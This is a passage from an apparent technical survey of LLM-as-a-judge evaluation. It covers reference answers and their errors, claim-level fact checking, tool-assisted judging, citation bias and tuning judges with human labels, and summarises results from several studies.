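| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 62.1% |

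Claude Opus 5.5's kappa was 0.982 with the reference answer and 0.557 without it. Giving it passages retrieved from the literature instead raised kappa only to 0.576.

Without a reference, the overall score from Claude Opus 5.5 was only 2.6 points too high, because its mistakes mostly cancelled out. They did not cancel out for the system that answered by querying the device database. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that relied on retrieved text, so it scored the database system at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%. With the reference, it passed only 0.8% of the database system's wrong answers. The two Qwen judges did worse without references. Both ranked a system with no documents first, though it got 4.2% of questions right.

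The case for references is strongest on these questions, because nobody can recall the median efficiency of several hundred devices. Without the reference, a judge can check only whether an answer is plausible. With the reference and a tolerance rule, grading is almost mechanical. The judge has to find a figure in a few sentences of prose and compare it with another, and the kappa of 0.982 shows that Claude Opus 5.5 can do this. References probably help less on questions whose answers the judge already knows.

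Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same dependence on references in three languages. Without a reference, their judges tended to pass wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human labels where those were available. The 85% is the highest figure from any setting, so it doesn't show the usual size of the effect.

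Leaving out the reference can also make a judge too strict. In the solar-cell test, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 31% of correct answers and passed only 11% of wrong ones. The overall score it gave was still too high because there were about four times as many wrong answers as correct ones. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them, which requires writing or checking references for only part of the test.

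### When the reference is wrong

MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they used and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3. A judge that followed this reference would mark correct answers wrong and accept any that repeated GPT-4's mistake.

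To measure the damage, the researchers edited expert references to add an error that changed the final answer, while keeping the original style. They also tried references from unrelated questions, and GPT-4o references that people had checked and found correct. The comparison covers the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly and combines the results of all five judges.

| Reference | Kappa with human labels |
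|---|---|
| Expert's | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none. It mostly led judges to mark correct answers wrong. An irrelevant reference did little harm. A judge that followed every wrong reference perfectly would have failed nearly every answer, for a kappa near 0. The judges did slightly better than that, partly because they sometimes wrongly claimed that an answer matched the reference.

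Checked references from GPT-4o gave about two thirds of the benefit of expert references. On questions that the judge had answered incorrectly, they gave nearly all of it. Kappa on those questions was 0.52 with checked GPT-4o references, 0.57 with expert references and 0.22 with no reference. Each figure is uncertain by up to 0.09, so the two kinds of reference may be equally good there. An evaluator can therefore have a model draft the references and pay experts only to check them. Experts still have to write references for the questions that the model gets wrong, which for GPT-4o were about a third of BFF-Bench. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that references written by a model may increase the judge's bias towards that model's answers.

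Computing reference answers from data avoids arithmetic slips but carries over errors in the records. Han and colleagues found 13 records with efficiencies well above the best achieved by comparable cells that year. At least seven were from papers on cells for indoor or dim light, where measurements aren't comparable with those in full sun. Six of the 755 reference answers depended on these records. Leaving them out changed kappa by at most 0.005.

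Software can also corrupt a reference that a person got right. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-review system in which a program turned experts' comments into labels. If the program didn't find a particular piece of text, it recorded "no violation", even when the expert's comment described one. One contract lacked legally required tax clauses, but the program labeled it compliant. The model under evaluation flagged the missing clauses, and the judge, following the label, counted this as a false alarm.

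### When the judge ignores the reference

The contract judge followed its instructions, but many judges don't, at least when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones.

The researchers took about 3,450 questions from four existing datasets and paired each question's original reference with a replacement. For example, the original reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was "Shere Khan". In a random swap, the replacement was an answer of the same type from another question, here the actor Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounded reasonable. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, and the researchers checked these answers by hand. The judge graded every combination of answer and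 reference, and was supposed to pass an answer only if it matched the reference in the prompt.

Under this scoring, a judge that follows the reference gets 100%, and one that fails every answer gets 50%. A judge that relies entirely on its own knowledge gets 0% on the swapped references, because it passes the true answer and fails the one that matches the reference. The table shows results for five of the thirteen judges on SciQ, a set of school science questions, with random swaps.

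| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Passes answers that match the swapped reference (ideal 100%) | Passes the true answer (ideal 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning version) | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |

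Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on what they learned in training and disregard the reference. The last two columns suggest that this explanation is incomplete. GPT-4o rarely passed the true answer either, so it had not simply replaced the reference with its own knowledge. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both. The small Qwen 3 model passed most answers that agreed with either one.

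Other results do support the researchers' explanation. Replacing the reference with the judge's own answer to the question barely changed accuracy, so judges had no trouble with the grading procedure itself. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It fell less for questions whose answers change quickly, where a model's training is a weaker guide.

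According to the paper, all thirteen judges share the failure, and greater size doesn't fix it. Some larger Qwen models did fall further than smaller ones. But GPT-5, released in August 2025 and the newest judge in the experiment, lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of dataset and swap, which suggests that the problem is largely limited to older or weaker judges. The experiment included no judges from 2026, and Han and colleagues didn't give Claude Opus 5.5 any deliberately wrong references, so neither study shows how current models handle such conflicts.

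Changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent. The researchers tried four alternative prompts with GPT-4o and measured how many accuracy points it lost on SciQ when the references changed.

| Prompt | Loss, random swap | Loss, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Shown examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
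| Asked to reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Asked to reason, with a vote over several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Asking the judge for reasoning improved its verdicts when the wrong reference was plausible but worsened them when it was absurd. The researchers read 50 cases from the random swaps in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In every case, the judge had argued from its own knowledge that the reference was mistaken. For the *Jungle Book* question, it wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

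### Is it an error to overrule a reference?

The swapped-reference experiment counted that verdict on *The Jungle Book* as an error, even though it was right about the book. Krumdick and colleagues scored judges against the true answers instead, so the same behaviour counted in the judge's favour. In one of their examples, an edited reference swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two ways of saving for old age. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed a correct answer, although its prompt had said that the reference was always correct. They saw GPT-4o do this several times but never saw another judge do it.

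In the random swaps, GPT-4o marked most answers that matched the wrong reference as wrong, but in the plausible swaps it accepted between 60% and 80% of them, depending on the dataset. Wrong references also often misled GPT-4o and the other judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because some errors were more obvious than others. The random swaps gave absurd answers to short factual questions, while the plausible swaps gave reasonable-sounding ones, and Krumdick and colleagues put small errors in long financial calculations. If so, judges are most likely to follow a wrong reference when a person would also have trouble noticing the error.

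Whether overruling the references improves the scores depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose that a judge can answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, that 2% of the references are wrong, and that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. The judge will be right and the reference wrong on about 16 questions, and the reverse will be true on about 196. Always using the judge's answer would therefore introduce far more errors than it corrected. If 30% of the references were wrong, the judge alone would be right on about 240 questions and the reference alone on about 140, so using the judge's answer would be better. Real judges do not overrule at random, so these figures are only a guide, but well-checked references should normally take precedence.

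Following the reference makes the most sense when the evaluator has information that the judge could not have. For example, a law may have changed since the judge was trained, or a company's policy may differ from common practice. In the fire-safety study, the National Fire Agency's official answers defined what was correct, regardless of what GPT-4o had learned elsewhere.

Ambiguous questions are harder to judge, even with a reference answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts from a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that had references and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed it was about who played the girl in the 2003 film. The evaluated model took it to be about the characters' names and correctly said that they have none. The judge ignored the reference and passed the answer. The paper counts this as a mistake but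 acknowledges that the answer was hard to fault.

An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two policies by asking the judge to follow the reference in its verdict and add a separate note if the reference looks wrong. Krumdick and colleagues gave their human labellers much the same instruction. People can then review the flagged references, correct any that are wrong and regrade the affected answers. This would not catch errors that the judge doesn't flag.

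A mistaken test case can also serve as a check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a set of 47 contract tests that accidentally included one requiring the model to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No competent model would do so, so a perfect score on the set was a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Tasks with many acceptable answers

References work best when all correct answers have the same content, but a news article can have many good summaries that select different facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on summaries in which people had marked each sentence as accurate or not. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.565 when the judge saw only the summary and 0.552 when it also saw a correct reference summary, so the reference didn't help.

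Showing the judge the original article increased its precision, the share of its complaints that point to real errors, but adding a reference answer removed 82% of that increase. A likely reason is that the judge treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even when they were in the article. The same researchers found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer.

The fire-safety judge made a similar mistake on questions that did have official answers, failing correct responses that were more specific than the reference. Reference writers can reduce this problem by marking which details an answer must contain and stating that additional correct details are acceptable. No such list can cover every fact a good summary might include, so a judge grading summaries needs the article itself.

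## What can search, documents and test runs add when there is no reference answer?

A judge with no reference answer can still check an output against the material the output was supposed to be based on. Kumar and colleagues describe a retrieval system, which finds relevant passages and answers from them. A user asked it for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and it replied that its passages didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

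On the labelled summaries discussed above, giving the judge the source article mattered more than the choice of judge. It raised the balanced accuracy of three judges with very different prices from at most 0.587 to at least 0.775, and Youden's J from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | Whether the document supports a claim | Whether the document is right or up to date |
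| Web search | Whether published sources agree with a claim | Which source to trust; facts that nobody has published |
| Database or official record | A listed value or status on a given date | Anything missing from the record |
| Code execution | Whether a program works on the inputs tried | Other inputs; whether the code is readable |
| Calculator or proof checker | Whether a calculation or proof is valid | Whether it answers the original question |

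Test runs and calculations leave the least to the judge's opinion. A proof-checking program, for example, accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows from the rules, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes judges that already use test runs and linters (programs that look for suspicious code), but lists formal verification only as a future possibility. Most judges that use tools receive them only at grading time, but *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge, TIR-Judge, to write code, run it and revise its reasoning based on the output.

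A judge given documents has to find the relevant part, and extra text can get in the way. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source caught 98% as many errors as with the whole source. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors caught by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document was more harmful, raising false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

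### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, and a judge that reads it as a whole can easily miss a wrong one. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a trusted source supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks each fact with web searches, so it can handle a wider range of subjects.

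To illustrate the procedure, suppose a model writes this short answer, adapted from an example in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025): "Work on the Leaning Tower of Pisa began in 1173. It ended in 1372, and the tower has nine storeys."

1. **Split the answer.** It makes three claims, about the start date, the end date and the number of storeys.
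2. **Make each claim self-contained.** "It ended in 1372" becomes "Work on the Leaning Tower of Pisa ended in 1372", because a search for the original wording would find nothing useful.
3. **Retrieve evidence.** The checker searches for each claim separately.
4. **Judge support.** A language model compares each claim with what the search returned.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** The checker turns the three verdicts into a score for the answer.

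| Self-contained claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the Leaning Tower of Pisa began in 1173 | Histories of the tower give 1173 | Supported |
| Work on the Leaning Tower of Pisa ended in 1372 | Histories of the tower give 1372 | Supported |
| The Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys | Descriptions give eight, including the bell chamber | Contradicted |

SAFE also drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites a criticism from the developers of VeriScore, a later checker, that this step removes many verifiable claims. VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice.

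The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to report the share of supported claims, here 2/3, but a model could then get a perfect score by stating a single safe fact. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that VeriScore discourages this by also comparing the number of supported claims with K, the median number across all models' answers to the same kind of question. If K is 4, the tower answer scores 2/3 for precision and 2/4 for coverage, and their harmonic mean is 0.57. An answer consisting of one supported claim would score 1 for precision but 1/4 for coverage, for a harmonic mean of 0.40.

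An evaluator who needs a pass/fail verdict could fail any answer that contains an unsupported claim. Longer answers are then more likely to fail because of the checker's mistakes, since each claim is another chance for one. If the checker marks 95% of true claims as supported and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 claims, all true, will pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Splitting an answer into claims also doesn't reveal what the answer left out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with reference answers and candidate answers that contained only half of the required content. The judge was supposed to call these candidates partially supported. GPT-4.1 did so for 16% of them when it split up the candidate, about 47% when it graded the whole candidate against a rubric, and 87% when it split up the reference and looked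 for each part in the candidate. Splitting the candidate worked at least as well as the rubric on common misconceptions, where the problem was a false claim rather than a missing one.

Zhang made the incomplete answers mechanically and counted any omission as a fault. On 60 items that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting the candidate was more accurate than the rubric. The better method therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants completeness or only accuracy. Without a reference, the judge has no list of what a complete answer should contain and can't tell from a count such as K whether the important facts are there.

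### How well claim checkers agree with people

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared claim checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers whose claims people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The macro-F1 score below is the average of a checker's F1 scores on the two kinds of claim. The last column is one minus specificity, calculated over claims instead of whole answers.

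| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 36 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE (2024) | 107 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore (2024) | 19 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE (2025) | 38 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 16 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B (2026) | 3 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0 | 54.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

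EAVer needs few searches because it groups claims about the same subject, searches only when it is unsure, and reuses what it finds. Its developers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,447 examples of this process. With neither that training nor search, the same model accepted nearly every unsupported claim.

Without searching, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, had a higher macro-F1 than any checker that preceded EAVer. But on a second dataset it passed 69% of unsupported claims, while EAVer passed 42%. EAVer had an advantage there because its training examples came from the same source. Zheng and colleagues compared complete systems, so their results don't separate the benefit of search from the ability of the underlying model. Even the best checkers in the table passed more than a third of the unsupported claims, so the share of claims that a checker marks as supported needs correcting,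 just as a raw pass rate does.

A targeted second search can help a judge more than simply retrieving more evidence. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on sentences with human labels. The model rejected 16% of the unsupported sentences when given ten search snippets per sentence, 11% with twenty, and 9% with longer extracts from full web pages. A second search aimed at the part of the sentence that the first had left uncertain raised the rejection rate from 16% to 52%, while the share of supported sentences that passed fell from 95% to 89%. J rose from 0.11 to 0.41.

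Wang and colleagues also argue that splitting every sentence causes errors because a fragment can lose the context it needs, so their checker splits only complex sentences. But on the 2,468 sentences both systems covered, its balanced accuracy was 0.738 and VeriScore's was 0.744, so splitting seems to do little harm when the verdict is either supported or unsupported. Their checker was better at distinguishing false claims from claims the evidence didn't settle.

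Technical reports are harder to check because the evidence for one sentence may be spread over several papers. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), SAFE's verdicts on claims from such reports were correct only 56% of the time. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It was correct 83% of the time with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, and 87% with GPT-5.

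The human labels in this study needed checking too. Specialists with PhD-level training judged claims from their own fields and got only 61% right on hidden test claims with known answers. Over three further rounds, they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, and their accuracy rose to 91%. On 16% of the test claims, the specialist had been right and the AI checker was wrong, but specialists switched to the wrong answer on only about a sixth of these. The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were much easier to sway, but they were judging subjective themes and saw no evidence for the model's suggestions. DeepFact-Eval was one of the checkers whose verdicts the specialists reviewed, so the final labels may favour it over SAFE.

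### Letting the judge choose its tools

Findeis and colleagues built a system that compares two responses to the same prompt and picks tools for each comparison. A language model first answers set questions about each response, such as whether it contains arithmetic worth checking. The system then runs every tool that seems useful based on those answers. Finally, a language model reads the prompt, both responses and the tool results, and picks the better response. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge's verdict. If a tool seems useful for only one response, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

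The fact-checking tool follows SAFE but skips the relevance step, because a false statement counts against a response even if it is off topic. The code tool uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own unit tests and run the program several times. The maths tool uses the same interpreter with instructions to check calculations, because the researchers found that the general code tool worked poorly on maths.

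Existing tests were too easy for most judges, so the researchers made harder ones. For long factual answers, they took 100 pairs of responses from GPT-4o-mini and inserted one to three errors into one response of each pair. For code, they paired 310 correct solutions to competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For maths, they paired GPT-4o's wrong answers to 116 school-level problems with the correct answers. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of harder maths problems.

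The table shows how often the judge picked the correct response, where guessing would give 50%. The short prompt asks for the better response. The detailed prompt, from the ArenaHard benchmark, also tells the judge to write its own answer first.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
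| Competition code | GPT-3.5 Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

Running the code made the largest difference. Without running it, the judges did worse than guessing because they preferred GPT-4's failed programs, perhaps for their style. On factual answers, a more detailed prompt gave most of the apparent benefit of search and costs far less. When they didn't call a tie, three human annotators picked the correct response 77% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did with the detailed prompt alone.

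Tools did not help on every task. On the 116 school-level problems, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt did better without them. On simple coding tasks, where judges based on GPT-4-class models were already more than 97% accurate, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. On general chat and safety questions, the system usually used the ordinary judge instead and lost less than 2 points.

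The researchers read 30 of the system's mistakes on chat and safety questions where it had used a tool. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool, for example by fact-checking two responses to a dangerous request when it should have preferred the one that refused. In 18, the ordinary judge was wrong as well, so the tool had only failed to help. Giving GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps brought no clear improvement on any of the four datasets. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less guidance.

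### Supported by the source, or true?

A judge that checks an answer against a supplied document measures groundedness, meaning whether the document supports the answer. This can differ from whether the answer is true, because the document may be out of date or may omit a correct fact that the model learned in training.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness and for correctness. GPT-5.4 did the same, using the passages the bot had retrieved. The table gives weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

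| Bot tested | Groundedness, judge and people | Correctness, judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, as deployed | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Full-precision model on another service | 0.39 | 0.46 |

For the bot as deployed, the judge agreed moderately with people about groundedness and hardly at all about correctness. Its average groundedness score was close to the human one (1.67 against 1.63), but its average correctness score was too high (1.44 against 1.24). Checking the judge only on groundedness would not have revealed its problems with correctness. Correctness was also harder for people to judge. Their average kappa with one another was 0.60, compared with 0.87 for groundedness.

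Agreement on correctness rose to 0.46 when the same language model ran at full precision, so the low figure doesn't hold in general. Farinas and colleagues suggest that the judge agrees more with people when answers are better, but the two versions also ran on different services with different retrieval code. With only 43 questions, some of the change could also be due to chance. Still, the judge was less reliable on the compressed version, which matters to anyone deploying such a model to save money.

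A judge that sees only what the bot retrieved also can't detect when retrieval has missed something. The bot searched a collection of ten passages and kept six for each question, yet missed the needed passage for 4 of the 36 questions that the collection could answer. If the bot then refuses to answer, the refusal is consistent with the retrieved text even though the collection contains the relevant policy.

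Evaluators can check whether sources support a claim separately from whether the claim is true. The judge prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, requires one verdict on whether the cited sources support a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Under the same prompt, a source that fails to load doesn't count as contradicting the claim. Huang and colleagues go further and check claims against the wider scientific literature, because a report may accurately cite a paper that is outdated or disputed.

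### When the evidence is missing or out of date

Official records can help a judge notice that a source is out of date, but an incomplete record can be worse than none. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with the technical documents that define internet standards. They wrote answers that cited a document a newer one had replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, with no statement that one had replaced the other. In some tests it also saw an entry from a record of replacements.

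With a complete record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements, so the record listed those 24 old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Both documents, no record | Both documents and the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
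| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could often work out the replacement from the documents, but when given the record they mostly accepted its listing. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or calling it an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. Either change also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

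A short program that looks up each cited document in the record would have caught every replacement listed there but none of the 24 that were missing, so the judges added little beyond what the lookup could do. An evaluator could instead run the lookup separately, have the judge compare the documents without seeing the record, and send any disagreement between the two to a person.

Web searches can also mislead a model when a question has no known answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions. With search, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but they correctly declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable ones (47.7%, down from 54.7%). The models were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge that searches for support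 for an unverifiable claim could make the same kind of mistake.

### Citations that only look like evidence

Judges sometimes give an answer credit for having citations without checking whether the citations add anything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) introduces TraceJudgeBench to measure this. The benchmark pairs each of 200 answers to questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, with a second version that adds source labels and evidence blocks but no new content. The right verdict on each pair is a tie. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

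Source labels alone had a strong effect, while extra text without them had a weaker one, so length did not explain the preference. In their written reasons, the judges often described the cited version as better supported or easier to verify. The preference was much weaker when one answer was plainly wrong, and the judges chose the correct answer on at least 93% of those pairs in the reported settings.

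Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this with four increasingly strict instructions telling the judge to ignore citations. To test whether the judges could still recognise real differences, they made 100 pairs of answers that both reached the right conclusion. Only one answer in each pair had citations, and it omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

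With no instruction about citations, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time. Under the strictest prompt, which required a tie unless there was a substantive difference, it did so only 2% of the time, and Claude and DeepSeek did so 11% to 15% of the time. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Because that prompt pushes judges toward ties, the results for the next strictest one, which told judges to put correctness first, are more informative. Under that prompt, Claude chose the complete answer in 71.5% of cases and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and the rest were again ties. An evaluator who tested it only on pairs with identical content would see the bias disappear but would not see that judges also called ties when one answer was more complete.

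Less strict prompts may avoid most of the damage. On 50 pairs of financial answers, the judges still chose the complete answer 88% to 98% of the time under the three least strict prompts. One of these prompts asked the judges to assess quality and ignore citations, and it produced ties on at least 96% of a separate set of pairs that people considered nearly equal.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-step method called TRACE. The first step rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, without the citation formatting, and the judge then compares the two records. With TRACE, the three commercial judges chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of the HotpotQA pairs. This result doesn't show how much removing the citation formatting helped, because the first step also does part of the grading by noting missing support. TRACE costs more than five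 times as much as a single verdict, about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

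## How are human labels used to tune a judge and rescale its scores?

Reference answers, documents and tools supply facts that a judge lacks. They help less when the judge applies different standards from people, as when it approves a slogan that a company's designers would reject. Labels from those designers show which slogans they accept and which they reject. An evaluator can use the labels to rewrite the judge's prompt, retrain the judge, choose between several judges, or rescale a judge's scores to match people's.

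### Rewriting the prompt from disagreements

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes a typical procedure, using the tool for mottos and colour palettes mentioned earlier.

1. Experts write a rubric, label 30 to 50 outputs as pass or fail, and give a reason for each label.
2. They compare their labels and revise the rubric until their kappa with one another is at least 0.61.
3. The judge grades the same outputs, with the rubric and a few labelled examples in its prompt.
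4. The developer groups the outputs on which the judge and the experts disagree, reads the reasons, and rewrites the prompt.
5. The developer reruns the judge and keeps revising until it meets its targets.
6. Experts label new outputs for a final check.

The experts have to agree before the judge is tuned, because a judge can't match two standards at once. If one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours, the rubric needs to be revised first.

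The written reasons suggest what to change. Suppose the judge passes five palettes that the experts failed and, for four of them, wrote that the colours didn't suit the company's industry. The guide's rubric already has a question about industry, so rewording it may not help. Adding one of the four palettes to the prompt, with the expert's reason, gives the judge an example to follow. Willison (2024) summarises a similar process from the engineer Hamel Husain, in which experts write critiques detailed enough for a new employee to understand, and the developer reuses them as examples. Husain thinks the main benefit is that the process gets people to study their data carefully.

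A ready-made rubric is a poor substitute for this work. Soumik tested one covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with a paper by Thakur and colleagues. Adding the rubric to the prompts of five judges changed their agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, it lowered the agreement of Llama 3.3 70B from 66.5% to 58.5%. Soumik didn't test rubrics written from labels, but the results suggest that a list of general qualities adds little to what a judge already considers.

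### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that experts often don't know their criteria before they start, although the procedure assumes they do. The paper introduces EvalGen, an interface that suggests grading criteria and generates several checks for each, written as short programs or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, a person grades some of the outputs, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those grades.

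In a study of people using the interface, the researchers observed what they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them decide on their criteria. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the specific outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

Because of drift, an expert's first and last labels may follow different standards. An expert might pass ten mottos, notice that most of them repeat the company's name, and start failing mottos that do. If the early labels stay as they are, the judge will disagree with some labels whatever prompt the developer writes. The expert should relabel the early outputs once the rubric has settled, and only then label the outputs for the final check.

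Drift towards the judge is harder to notice. Chrome for Developers suggests having one expert and one LLM label the same outputs and revising the rubric until they agree. This improves the labels if the LLM's reason for a label reveals something the expert overlooked. But if the expert drops a requirement because the LLM can't apply it, agreement rises while the score stops measuring something the expert cared about. The guide also suggests having an LLM write the first labels for experts to correct. Schroeder and colleagues found that people tend to adopt a model's suggestions, so these labels are unsuitable for measuring the judge.

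### Why the final check needs new labels

A judge can match the labels used to tune it for reasons that don't carry over to other outputs. Most obviously, it can copy the answers to labelled examples in its prompt. Picking the best of many prompts also inflates agreement. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on 50 labelled outputs, and each prompt would agree with the experts on 80% of outputs in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will, on average, agree with the experts on about 90% of the 50 outputs, purely by luck. Real prompts share many of their errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

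Chrome for Developers recommends resampling the labelled outputs to show that a high score isn't luck. But resampling can't remove the inflation that comes from choosing the prompt using those same outputs. Only labels that weren't used in the tuning can remove it.

The guide calls for 15 to 20 new labels, which is enough to reveal a serious failure but not to measure the judge's accuracy precisely. If the judge matches 18 of 20 labels, the 95% interval around its 90% agreement runs from about 70% to 97%. If one output in ten is bad, the 20 outputs will include only about two bad ones from which to estimate specificity. If the developer changes the prompt after seeing the result, the 20 outputs become tuning data, and the next check needs new ones.

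### Fine-tuning a judge

Fine-tuning uses labels to change the model itself, often so that a small model can grade as well as a much larger one. In a common method, a "teacher" model writes an explanation and a verdict for each training item, and the verdict counts as right if it matches the label. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the teacher's responses that reach the right verdict, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour those responses over ones that reach the wrong verdict.

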